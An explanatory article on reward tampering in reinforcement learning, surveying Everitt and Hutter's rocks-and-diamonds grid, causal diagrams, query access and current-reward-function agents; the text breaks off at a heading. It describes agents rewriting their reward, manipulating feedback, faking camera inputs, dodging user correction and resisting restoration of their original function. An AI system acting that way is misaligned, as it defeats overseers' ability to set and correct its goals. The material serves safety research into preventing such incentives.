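# What access to the reward function agents need to avoid tampering with their own rewards

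## Reward tampering and why agents may have reason to do it

Reward tampering occurs when a reinforcement learning agent improperly influences the process that computes its reward. Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent takes an action, moves from one state of its environment to a new one, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. In chess, the states are board positions, the actions are moves, and the reward comes only at the end: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. A self-driving car might receive a positive reward for reaching its destination and negative rewards for breaking traffic rules.

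The reward function is the rule that turns information about a state into a number, the reward. The designer writes it to express the task. In chess, the reward function is not part of the board, so no move can change it. Elsewhere it is usually a program running on a computer, and for a robot that computer is always in the world the robot acts in. An agent with enough knowledge and access could alter the program. If the altered program gives more reward than the original, an agent built only to collect reward has a reason to alter it, regardless of what the designer intended.

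In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) distinguish three ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can change the reward function itself, for example by hacking the program. If people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent can influence that feedback, such as by asking its user a leading question (feedback tampering). It can also give the reward function false information about the state (input tampering). A robot could do this by gluing a picture in front of its camera so that the task looks finished. The oldest demonstration of the first method is an experiment from the 1950s, in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats trigger them with a button. The rats pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. This experiment is the origin of the word "wireheading", which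 the literature often uses for an agent that rewrites its own reward.

All three routes differ from reward gaming, in which an agent exploits a fault in the reward function without changing any part of the reward process. Suppose a designer wants diamonds brought to a goal area but writes a program that counts every object there. An agent that brings in rocks is gaming the program, which still runs as written. If the program were correct and the agent edited it to count rocks, that would be tampering. Many writers call both "reward hacking", but the remedies differ. A better-written reward function fixes gaming but doesn't prevent tampering, because an agent can overwrite a perfect function as easily as a bad one.

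### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and Hutter's running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two further tiles on the grid hold the reward parameters, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, and at every time step the reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. In this 2019 version, the parameters start out correct, with Θ_diamond at +1 and Θ_rock at −1. An agent that pushes one diamond into the goal area and leaves the rocks alone collects 1 per step. If it first walks over the rock tile and then brings in the diamond and one rock, it collects 2 per step, although the original formula would give 1 − 1 = 0. Each additional rock widens the gap between the collected reward and the original formula's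 value by 2 per step. The agent gets the highest reward by flipping Θ_rock and filling the goal area with every diamond and rock it can reach.

A revised version from 2021, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as additional authors, starts from the opposite situation. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) describe the new layout in their survey *Causal Machine Learning*. The initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and it switches to the intended setting when the agent passes a tile that represents the user. The agent can now go wrong either by stepping on a parameter tile, as before, or by walking around the user and so keeping the faulty function, which happens to give high reward.

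The second layout is closer to practice, where first drafts of a reward function are often wrong and somebody has to fix them. It also shows that tampering can't simply mean any change to the reward function, since here the user wants one of the changes and the agent does wrong by avoiding it. Everitt and Hutter had already distinguished tampering from user corrections and accidents in 2019, based on who or what caused the change. They want agents that don't tamper, avoid accidents, and welcome or at least tolerate correction.

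The grid is an instance of a more general model. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning environment, consists of states, actions, a reward function R(s) and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function is ordinarily fixed. To let the agent change it, Everitt and Hutter split the full state at time t into the proper state S_t, which in the grid covers the agent's position, the rocks and the diamonds, and the reward parameter Θ_t. The reward is R(S_t; Θ_t), so Θ_t determines how the proper state is rewarded. They call the result a Markov decision process with a modifiable reward function.

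One simplifying assumption in the paper is that the reward parameter has no direct effect on the proper state. This holds on the grid, where flipping a tile moves no rocks, and roughly holds in most cases of interest. It fails when other parties can read an agent's code and use it to decide whether to deal with the agent, because changing the reward function then changes what those parties do.

An ordinary planning agent simulates the future under each policy it could follow and picks the policy with the largest total reward. For each simulated step k, it adds R(S_k; Θ_k), where Θ_k is the parameter at that step of the simulation. If the simulated future contains a flipped tile, the agent uses the flipped parameter to score it, so it rates the plan highly by a standard that the plan itself changed.

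### Reading the incentive off a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) lists earlier work on tampering with the reward signal, the agent's observations, the reward function and the training of that function, going back to Schmidhuber in 2007 and Omohundro in 2008. Most of that work relied on philosophical argument or on a mathematical model built for one problem. Causal influence diagrams offer a common way to analyze all of these kinds of tampering.

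Such a diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Squares represent the agent's decisions, circles represent events, and diamonds represent the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes, which here are the rewards. A solid arrow means one thing affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. No chain of arrows may loop back on itself.

Everitt and Hutter's diagram of the modifiable process covers three time steps and contains two kinds of route from the first action to a later reward. In the first, A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the agent acts, the world changes, and the reward reflects the change. The designer wants the agent to earn its reward this way. The second route, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, also continues from Θ₂ through Θ₃ to R₃. Here the agent raises its reward by changing Θ, which determines how states of the world are rewarded. This doesn't benefit the user, who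 cares about rocks and diamonds and hardly ever about Θ for its own sake.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned this reading into a theorem. Let D be the agent's decision, U its total utility and X some variable in between. Write U_{X_d} for the utility that would result if the decision were changed to d only in its effect on X, with everything else going ahead as before. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent knows,

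E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

for some such d. Put in words, it would matter to the agent if it could steer X separately from everything else it affects. The theorem covers settings with a single decision, though choosing a whole policy at the outset can count as one. It states that a diagram *admits* such an incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node.

A diagram that "admits" an incentive shows only that the incentive is possible, because it includes the arrows but not the numbers. If no path runs through X, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, and the designer may rule it out. If a path does run through X, some choice of numbers produces the incentive, but the system at hand may have different ones. Everitt and Hutter therefore claim only that standard agents *may* have an incentive to tamper with the reward function. They note an exception when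 the reward function already gives every state the maximum, since the agent then has nothing to gain. The grid gives a less artificial exception. With three steps left in the episode, the agent would lose more reward by walking to the rock tile than it could gain, while with three hundred left it would gain much more than it lost. Both episodes have the same pattern of arrows, repeated over more or fewer steps.

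A diagram also cannot rank incentives by strength, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and the person drawing it has to know the causal relationships in advance. This last condition is the most worrying. Everitt and Hutter imagine an automated system administrator that inspects a suspicious process and finds a variable in memory that perfectly tracks its own reward. Nobody would have drawn an arrow for that connection beforehand. A missing path in the diagram is therefore good evidence only if the machine also lacks the causal connections that the diagram omits.

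Still, designers can use the method to look for a remedy that removes the path. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and collects reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to change those opinions. (Kaddour and colleagues report a simulation by Evans in which a learning algorithm polarized its users early so that later recommendations would succeed more often.) If the reward instead comes from clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, the path is removed because changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward. The system still has an incentive to pick posts the user would like.

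### When tampering is the best policy

An assumption about the size of the rewards can establish that tampering increases an agent's reward, even if a diagram can't. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) considers an agent that maximizes its expected discounted reward in any finite environment, including one it can only partly observe. Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. Nayebi adds an action called REWIRE, which permanently replaces all later rewards with a constant r̄, and assumes that r̄ is more than twice the highest reward the agent could earn without tampering.

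If the highest genuine reward is M, an agent that never rewires can collect at most M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1 − γ). An agent that rewires at once collects r̄/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, M = 1 and r̄ = 2.5, the first agent collects at most 10 and the second collects 25. Waiting doesn't help either, because each step of delay replaces a reward of r̄ with a smaller one. Rewiring is therefore optimal whenever the action is available, whatever the agent believes about the hidden state of the world.

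The calculation assumes that the agent receives r̄ from the step on which it rewires. If the first r̄ came a step later, a sufficiently impatient agent might prefer to do the task as intended. The factor of two is larger than necessary here, since any constant above M would work. Nayebi uses the extra margin for a separate result about agents that pass through catastrophic states to reach a large reward.

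Mathematically, the proposition does little more than restate its premise. If tampering yields more reward than anything else, an agent that maximizes reward will tamper. The proposition adds that neither uncertainty about the world nor clever planning prevents this. The substantive question is whether real systems contain anything like REWIRE. A reward stored as an ordinary number, with no upper limit enforced outside the agent's reach, comes uncomfortably close. The tiles on the grid don't qualify, because flipping one earns no reward until the agent has also moved some rocks.

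Trained agents also don't always do what is optimal. Everitt and Hutter study incentives because these indicate how agents will behave as they become more capable, but they grant that actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed. Small experiments suggest that the gap between optimal and actual behaviour can be narrow when the tampering action is easy to reach. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports on agents with homeostatic rewards, which are highest when some internal quantity stays near a set level. When these agents had an action that tampers with the reward, they used it in all 80 runs across four conditions. In one condition, 1 of 20 runs solved the task, against 20 of 20 comparison runs without the tampering; in another, 0 of 20 did, against 20 of 20. An optimal policy computed for one setting tampered only once or twice and still reached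 the goal, so the failures probably came from how the agents learned as well as from what the reward favoured.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes a similar collapse. Agents had to solve a puzzle in which a key opens a door, helped by an additional reward that an automated search had found. All 20 runs solved it without a free reset action, but only 4 did with one. Average learning with the reset also fell below what the task's own reward had achieved alone, though that comparison used different random seeds. The paper calls the behaviour "wireheading-like" but describes its criterion, more than one press of the reset per episode, as weak because a long failing episode easily exceeds it.

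In both experiments, the researchers placed the shortcut among the agent's ordinary actions, where random exploration was bound to find it. The results are therefore evidence about whether an agent keeps tampering as it learns, once it has found out how. They don't test whether an agent is capable of finding a way into a reward program that nobody meant it to reach.

### Guarding the reward function or changing the objective

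Designers can respond in two broad ways. They can guard the reward process against tampering, for instance by encrypting the program or isolating it on a separate machine. Or they can change what the agent optimizes so that it would gain nothing by tampering.

Everitt and Hutter do not expect guarding to scale indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Nobody has proved this, but the structure of the problem supports it. A guarded agent still has an incentive to tamper, and as it gets better at manipulating its surroundings, it also gets better at breaking in. The defender has to anticipate possible routes before the agent finds them. Complex software is also hard to secure. In some versions of Super Mario, a bug lets a particular sequence of moves inside the game execute arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to set the score directly.

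Guarding the reward function has other problems, even when agents aren't very capable. Guarding the program protects the function but not the feedback or the inputs, and the robot with a picture over its camera never needs to touch the program. The user must also still have access, since the reward function may be faulty and need correcting, as in the 2021 grid. The agent might use, imitate or block whatever channel provides that access.

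Guarding the reward function may still be enough for an agent of limited ability, and a designer can both guard it and remove the agent's motive to tamper. But only removing the motive is meant to keep working however competent the agent becomes.

Nayebi proposes removing the motive to tamper by replacing the single reward with five separate ones in strict order of priority, so that obedience to the user and preserving the off switch, among other things, outrank usefulness. Everitt and Hutter start with a smaller change, to how the agent scores future states. The planning agent on the grid goes wrong by scoring the future state S_k with the future parameter Θ_k. If it scored every imagined state with the current parameter instead, flipping a tile would add nothing to the total reward. To do this, the agent must be able to find out what its current reward function would give for a state it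 has never visited, which Everitt and Hutter call query access.

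## What query access to the reward function means

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns about its reward function from experience. Each time it enters a state, it receives one number, the reward for that state. To find out what reward another state would give, it has to go there or guess from the states it has seen.

With query access, the agent can specify any state, including one that has never occurred, and get back the reward that the current reward function assigns to that state. Everitt and Hutter describe this as decoupling information about the reward from the agent's current state. On the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent in an empty corner could ask about a goal area holding two diamonds and one rock. If the reward parameters are correct, the answer is 2 − 1 = 1 per step, and the agent would know this before pushing anything.

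Query access is a fairly modest requirement, because somebody usually wrote the reward function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that artificial agents have no inborn sense of reward, so a person must program a reward function even when the agent works in the physical world. Assuming that the agent doesn't know how the world will respond to its actions is reasonable, but there is less reason to hide the reward function from it. Yet designers typically supply the function as a black box that the agent can run only on its current situation.

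### Four grades of access

At the lowest level of access, the agent sees only the rewards it receives. It learns that a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 by pushing one in, and it learns what a rock is worth only by pushing in a rock. With query access, it can ask about the rock first and leave the rock where it is. It doesn't need to know why the answer is −1, since the reward function can remain a program that takes in a state and returns a number, with code the agent can't read. With a readable definition, the agent can see the formula, including both parameters and their values. Finally, the agent may be able to change the function, as it does on the grid by stepping on the parameter tiles.

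On such a small grid, queries are almost as good as a readable definition. An agent that knows the general form of the formula can ask for the reward of a goal area with one diamond and of another with one rock, and the two answers are the two parameters. If the reward function were a long program with a vast number of possible inputs, no practical number of queries would reveal everything, and an agent might learn much more by reading the code.

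The ability to change the reward function is separate from the ability to learn what it contains. A standard agent on the grid can flip both tiles, although it knows only the rewards it has received. It finds out what a tile does by stepping on it and observing its later rewards. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, has both abilities. It can rewrite any part of its source code, including its reward function, and it uses that function to score simulated futures.

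The argument that an agent has no motive to tamper assumes that the agent can query the reward function about every state it simulates. To compare a hundred plans of twenty steps each, the agent needs two thousand answers for a single decision. The argument is the same whether those answers come from a sealed program or from a formula the agent can read.

The designer also does not have to take away the agent's power to change the reward function. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter note that the agent in their grid can change the reward description as easily as before. The agent leaves it alone because changing it would not raise the plan's score.

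Received rewards are not enough, even for an agent that learns from them to predict the reward of states it hasn't visited. Everitt and Hutter distinguish such a predictor from query access. Suppose the agent, while exploring, has flipped the rock tile and then pushed a rock into the goal area. Its records now contain a state with a flipped tile, a rock in the goal area and a reward of +1. A predictor that fits the records well will predict +1 for similar states. In the notation of the grid, it predicts R(S_t; Θ_t), the reward the agent would actually receive at time t. The argument needs R(S_t; Θ_k), the reward that the function in place at planning time k would give to the same state. Better predictions make the problem worse, because an agent that correctly predicts the effects of tampering can tell that tampering would increase its reward.

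### Known, unknown and modifiable reward functions

Everitt and Hutter explain what access means in three formal cases. In the simplest, the agent has the reward function R(s) from the start, so it automatically has query access and can evaluate the function at any state. On a version of the grid without parameter tiles, the agent's planner contains the formula "diamonds minus rocks". A chess program that searches ahead has the same kind of access, because it can score a checkmate that never appears on the board.

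In the next case, the reward is R(S_t; Θ), where the parameter Θ is fixed but unknown to the agent. In a causal influence diagram, Θ has solid arrows into all the rewards but no dotted arrow into any decision. The agent starts with a prior P(Θ) over the possible parameters and updates it as rewards come in. Its best action can depend on everything that has happened so far, because earlier rewards carry information about Θ. The designer gives the agent query access by revealing Θ, which adds dotted arrows from Θ to the decisions.

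On the grid, Θ is two numbers, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, each either +1 or −1, so there are four possible reward functions. Suppose the goal area already holds one diamond and one rock when an agent without access starts, and its first reward is 0. It can rule out the two functions that treat rocks and diamonds alike, but until it adds or removes one of the objects, it can't tell whether the user wants diamonds and no rocks or rocks and no diamonds. If the designer tells it that Θ_diamond is +1 and Θ_rock is −1, it knows before it moves that the user wants diamonds and no rocks.

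To use the two numbers, the agent also needs the template R, which specifies that one number multiplies the diamonds and the other the rocks. Everitt and Hutter call this template the reward functional and treat it as given. In a real system, somebody would have to supply it along with Θ.

In the first two cases, access only saves the agent some exploration. The agent can't tamper with the reward function there, because its actions can't alter it. Tampering becomes possible in the third case, where the reward function R(S_t; Θ_t) is modifiable and its parameter Θ_t can differ from one step to the next.

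An agent that observes the whole grid can already see the parameter tiles, so revealing them in the earlier sense would add nothing. But it lacks the information that these tiles are its reward function. Without that information, the tiles are, to the agent, features of the grid like the rocks and the walls.

The full state can be written as X_t = (S_t, Θ_t), and the reward as F(X_t) = R(S_t; Θ_t), where F is a fixed function that takes in the whole grid, including the tiles, and returns the reward. An agent that knows F can evaluate it for any configuration of the grid, so by the standard of the first case it has full access to a known reward function. It will still tamper, because F gives 2 for a future with a flipped rock tile and one diamond and one rock in the goal area, whereas the reward function in force at the start, R(·; Θ₁), gives 0 for the same future.

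The agent therefore needs more than the ability to score any imaginable state. It must be able to vary the proper state while holding the parameter at its present value, which requires knowing which part of the full state is the parameter. This is what Everitt and Hutter mean by query access in the modifiable case.

The blog post shows that providing this access can be simple. In its version of the grid, which has more rocks than diamonds, the agent can push around words that describe what earns reward. Everitt and colleagues provide access by specifying to the agent how those words describe the reward function. They trained two value functions, which estimate what the agent can achieve from a given state: one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds. The current wording determined which of the two the agent maximized. A standard agent quickly learned to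 push the reward word and collected more reward. The agent with two value functions didn't tamper, and it gathered diamonds much better.

The designers gave this agent the equivalent of submitting a state to a reward program and getting back a number. They did this by splitting the reward into two quantities and telling the agent which words select which quantity. This was easy because they had built the grid themselves and knew exactly which objects in it made up the reward function.

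### Whether somebody has to label the world

In an online discussion of the 2019 paper, a commenter objected that the model clearly labels the actions that affect the agent's goal and separates them from the rest, when in the real world they would be a messy subset of all the actions that affect anything. Everitt replied that the agent in the model just has a set of actions, which change the environment and somehow lead to reward. He said that dividing the environment into the reward function and the proper state is a conceptual tool that helps the analyst distinguish welcome effects from unwelcome ones. He argued that the solution relies only on query access, which a designer could easily give to an agent embedded in its environment.

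But the paper uses that same division of the state to define query access to a modifiable reward function. If giving the agent access means telling it which part of its environment is the reward parameter, then both the method and the analysis use the labels.

Everitt's reply holds for actions. Neither the agent nor anyone else needs a list of the ways it could alter its reward function. Whether the agent steps on a tile, exploits a bug or persuades an operator to edit the file, it scores the resulting state with its present reward function, so the edit itself adds nothing to the score. This is an advantage over guarding the reward function. Designers of ordinary software also usually know where the reward program is, so they can give the planner a copy to call on simulated states without having to classify anything else in the world.

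The objection holds for the state. The designer decides what belongs to a query's input and what belongs to the function. Suppose a reward program reads its two weights from a settings file. The designer could let the agent run the program on imagined states with today's weights, so that editing the file gains the agent nothing. Or the agent could simulate the entire computer and run the program with whatever weights the simulated file contains. Plans that edit the file would then score higher, so the agent would again have a reason to edit it. Either arrangement could be described as query access for any state, but only in the first has the designer recognized the settings file as part of Θ.

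Everitt and Hutter require the reward returned by a query to depend only on the proper state, and a query that reads the simulated settings file breaks this condition. In the 2021 revision of the paper, they and their co-authors concede that their definition of tampering depends on interpreting part of the environment as the reward function, so nobody can identify tampering from a standard Markov decision process alone. On the grid, the parameter tiles count as a reward function only because of this interpretation.

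The remaining labelling is a smaller task than the commenter suggested, because it is easier to find the parts that determine the reward than to anticipate every action that might affect them. The task is close to trivial when one self-contained program produces the reward. It becomes easier to miss a part as more files, services and people help produce the reward, and each missed part is something the agent can change to increase its reward.

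### How the requirement became implicit in 2021

The 2021 revision has no section on query access. It introduces the design through the sum that the agent maximizes. At time k, in an episode that ends at time m, a standard agent maximizes

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m),

while the redesigned agent maximizes

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k).

The formulas for the two sums differ only in the subscripts of Θ, but to compute the second sum, the agent has to apply its current reward function to simulated states. The algorithms therefore still need query access, although the paper no longer presents it as a separate condition.

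Traces of the older wording remain in the revision. One of its assumptions is that when an agent queries a reward function about a later time step, the answer depends on the state at that step and not on the reward parameter at that step. Elsewhere, the authors remark that an implemented reward function takes a string of bits as input and is "arbitrarily queryable", whereas the relationship between the world and those bits is harder to query.

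The revision is otherwise more careful than the original. It separates the intended reward function from the implemented one and states its assumptions one by one, including that the reward function has no direct effect on the state and carries no information about how the state will change. But these assumptions all concern what the reward function may affect or depend on, not whether the agent can evaluate it. Someone who knows only the later version could easily miss how much the design requires of whoever builds the agent, especially when the reward isn't a program.

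### Reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues made the reward function readable so that agents could learn from fewer interactions with the environment. Their work doesn't address tampering. They propose writing the reward function as a reward machine, which is a finite state machine, meaning a system with a limited number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them.

The main example is a workplace laid out as a grid, with coffee, mail, an office and decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent must bring coffee to the office without breaking anything. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up coffee. If the agent then reaches the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

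A function δ_u gives the machine's next state, and a function δ_r gives the reward function that applies in each of its states. Rewards here depend on the whole transition (s, a, s′), which consists of the old state, the action and the new state. A labelling function L converts each transition into a list of the events that occurred, such as "coffee" or "office", and δ_u takes that list as an input.

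An agent that knows the machine can get more out of each step. Suppose it wanders into the office before it has any coffee. An ordinary learner concludes only that visiting the office is no way to obtain coffee. With a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines, the agent also computes what would have happened if the machine had been in u₁: it would have received 1 and finished the task. For every real transition, the method generates one experience for each state ū of the machine, with reward

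δ_r(ū)(s, a, s′).

By the time the agent finds the coffee, it has already started learning the way to the office. Adding this technique to tabular Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimated values, takes two lines of code. The combination still converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

A second method splits the task into one subtask for each transition in the machine. For a task that requires both coffee and mail, this yields nine subtasks, five that move the machine to a new state and four that keep it in the same state. The method can learn quickly but may settle on a worse route. The subtask "get coffee" rewards the agent for reaching coffee as soon as possible, so the agent goes to the nearest coffee even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. A third method uses only the machine's structure to compute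 extra rewards for progress, in a form known to leave the optimal policies unchanged.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested their methods on tabular and continuous problems. They report that agents that used the reward machine's structure needed less experience and learned better policies. When both used deep neural networks, the counterfactual method did slightly better than their earlier version of it. These results give designers a practical reason besides safety to expose the reward function to agents. They aren't evidence about tampering, because no action in these environments can rewrite the reward machine.

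The counterfactual method takes a transition that has happened and computes its reward under every state of the machine. To avoid tampering, an agent instead has to take states that haven't happened and score them all with its present reward function. An agent that holds the full machine can do this only if it can also apply L to imagined transitions. *Reward Machines* includes L in the definition of the problem, and *Counting Reward Automata* (2023), which builds on the same design, also relies on a labelling function to determine which events have occurred. In the office grid, L only has to look up the agent's position. If L were a detector working on camera images, the agent would need to imagine the images as well.

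The machine's state u resembles the reward parameter Θ, because each determines the current reward function. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an environment with a reward machine is an ordinary Markov decision process if u is counted as part of the state, just as the rocks-and-diamonds grid is if Θ is counted. Yet the agent should treat u and Θ in opposite ways, because moving from u₀ to u₁ is progress on the task, whereas flipping Θ_rock is tampering. If the agent held u fixed at u₀ while planning, it would assign a reward of 0 to every future, including those in which it delivers the coffee, and would have no reason to fetch the coffee. The transition probabilities and rewards don't distinguish progress from tampering, so the designer has to tell the agent to plan through changes in u and to hold the rules δ_u and δ_r fixed.

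## Planning with the current reward function

A current-reward-function agent plans by simulating the future, as any planning agent does, but it scores every simulated state with the reward function in force when it makes the decision. Let k be the time of the decision and m the last step of the episode. The agent chooses an action as follows:

1. It observes the current state S_k and the current reward parameter Θ_k.
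2. For each policy it could follow, it simulates the states S_{k+1}, …, S_m with its model of the environment.
3. It queries the reward function about each simulated state, holding the parameter at Θ_k.
4. It adds up the answers. If the environment is partly random, it repeats the simulation and averages the totals.
5. It picks the policy with the highest total and takes that policy's first action.

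A standard planner differs only in step 3, where it uses the parameter that the simulation predicts for each time t. It maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), with t running from k+1 to m, while the current-reward-function agent maximizes Σ R(S_t; Θ_k) over the same range. The current-reward-function agent might score higher if Θ_k were different, but Θ_k is fixed before it acts. Its actions can change only Θ_{k+1} and later parameters, which don't appear in its sum.

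After acting, the agent repeats the procedure with whatever parameter it then has. If a user, an accident or the agent itself has changed the parameter, the agent uses the new one to score everything from then on. A designer might prefer an agent that always uses its initial function, but Everitt and Hutter point out that such an agent would need a memory of that function. Since memories can change too, the analysis is much the same, with the current memory taking the place of the current function.

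### One diamond and three rocks

Suppose the grid holds one diamond and three rocks, and the parameters start at Θ_diamond = +1 and Θ_rock = −1. To keep the arithmetic short, the reward counts only once, at the end of the episode, and the agent has time for any plan. The two planners score four of the available plans like this:

| Plan | Goal area at the end | Final (Θ_diamond, Θ_rock) | Standard planner | Current-reward-function agent |
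|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather the diamond | 1 diamond | (+1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gather everything | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | (+1, −1) | −2 | −2 |
| Flip the rock parameter, gather the diamond | 1 diamond | (+1, +1) | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the rock parameter, gather everything | 1 diamond, 3 rocks | (+1, +1) | 4 | −2 |

The standard planner flips the parameter and gathers everything. The agent that plans with its current reward function scores that plan at 1 − 3 = −2, the same as gathering everything without the flip, because the flip doesn't change how it calculates the score.

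The third plan ties with the first because flipping the parameter doesn't change the reward the agent expects, at least if the agent assumes that it will go on to gather only the diamond. Whether that assumption is right depends on what the agent will do once its parameter has changed.

### From Gödel machines to observation-utility agents

The idea of judging changes by one's present standard goes back at least to Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, a paper that later appeared as a book chapter in 2007. The Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code, starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known about its environment, and a utility function u, which assigns a value to the machine's future. One part of the program searches for proofs. It runs a rewrite only after proving that

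u(run this rewrite now) > u(leave the code as it is and keep searching).

Both sides of the comparison use the current u, so a rewrite that replaced u with a function returning an enormous number for everything would have to be useful as measured by the old u. Ordinarily it would not be, because the rewritten machine would have no reason to keep pursuing the old goal.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward function tampering. They add that he doesn't discuss query access, although his solution, the Gödel machine, clearly relies on it. The machine has more than query access, because its axioms include the definition of u, so it can reason about that definition as well as evaluate u.

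Holding u fixed stops the machine from changing its rule for adding up rewards, but not from tampering with the outside signal that the rule refers to. The utility function that Schmidhuber presents as typical is the expected sum of the rewards that the machine will receive as inputs. One of his example axioms adds 3 to the total whenever two particular bits, which only outside inputs can change, are both 1. If the machine could prove that a rewrite would let it take over whatever sends those inputs, the rewrite would pass the test without changing u.

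In later designs, the agent calculates value itself instead of receiving it as a signal. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) described observation-utility maximization, in which an agent applies a utility function to its history of actions and observations. Abram Demski later wrote of observation-utility agents, which use their present utility function to evaluate predicted observations instead of predicting what number a reward device will output. Everitt has said that his current-reward-function agents correspond to Demski's observation-utility agents, and that Demski's "easy wireheading problem" is the same as reward function tampering.

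These descriptions specify how an agent should score a future but not which actions that future will contain. If the agent changes its reward function now, it will use the changed function to choose its later actions. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring took this into account in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), which treats agents whose actions can alter their own code.

### Three ways to value a self-modification

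In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) separated the question of which function scores the future from that of who will be acting in it. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function, or the whole policy, that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what real systems can do, since an agent that leaves itself alone under these conditions should also do so when it has fewer opportunities.

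Three types of agent evaluate the future differently. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, much as the standard planner does on the grid. The ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will choose all later actions. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts each later action from the policy it will have at that time.

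In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves such as "Knight F3" into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. Typing this command is the best possible action for the hedonistic agent. Utility per step lies between 0 and 1, so with discount factor γ the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), and the command guarantees that maximum. Afterwards the agent has no reason to play well, and may have a strong reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function. The realistic agent doesn't type the command, because a later self that is satisfied with any move would win fewer games. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it expects to play the same moves whether or not it changes its utility function.

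Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, the agent will also take optimal actions under every policy it later adopts, as judged by the original utility function. The proof works forward one step at a time. If a new policy would lead to worse actions than the old one after some possible observation, installing it would lower the expected utility of the present action, so an agent following an optimal policy would not install it. The agent may still modify itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that do no harm as judged by the original utility function.

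Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. This guarantee is weaker than the 2016 theorem, and it also holds for ignorant agents, because they can choose not to modify themselves. The 2016 theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. The theorem applies only to situations that the agent's own behaviour can lead to, so the agent might adopt a policy that would act badly in a situation that never arises.

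The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its self-modifications would do. An agent that has to learn this by trying them could ruin itself. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out the chess agent altering the program that runs the board so that it reports wins. That would change the utility function's input but not the function itself.

### TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents

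In the work on reward tampering, the realistic and ignorant agents are called TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents (in 2019, Everitt and Hutter called them TI-aware and TI-unaware). TI stands for time-inconsistency, which arises when an agent's earlier and later decisions optimize different reward functions. For example, if the parameters on the grid first reward both rocks and diamonds and later reward only diamonds, the agent may spend the first half of the episode pushing rocks into the goal area and the second half pushing them back out to make room.

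A TI-considering agent plans for this by backwards induction. It starts with the last decision of the episode and finds the best action for every combination of state and reward parameter, judged by that parameter. It then does the same for each earlier decision, using the later choices it has already worked out to predict what will follow.

Suppose the agent on the grid makes two decisions: whether to flip the rock parameter, and then whether to gather only the diamond or everything. At the second decision, an agent with parameters (+1, −1) would gather only the diamond, since 1 is more than −2, while an agent with (+1, +1) would gather everything, since 4 is more than 1. At the first decision the parameters are still (+1, −1), and the agent uses them to score both outcomes. Leaving the parameter alone leads to one diamond, worth 1. Flipping it leads to a diamond and three rocks, worth −2,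 so the agent leaves it alone.

A TI-ignoring agent uses the simpler five-step procedure, which treats all later actions as if they would serve the current parameter. It expects to gather only the diamond whether or not it flips the parameter, so both options score 1.

The two agents also need different amounts of access. The TI-ignoring agent only needs to query its current reward function, R(·; Θ_k), and its world model doesn't have to predict the parameter. The TI-considering agent must predict how the parameter will change and what an agent with the new parameter would do, so it must evaluate R(·; Θ) for every value the parameter might take, of which there are four on the grid. If the reward function were a file that the agent could replace with any program, there would be far too many possibilities to work through, and the agent would need an approximation.

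### Correction and accidents

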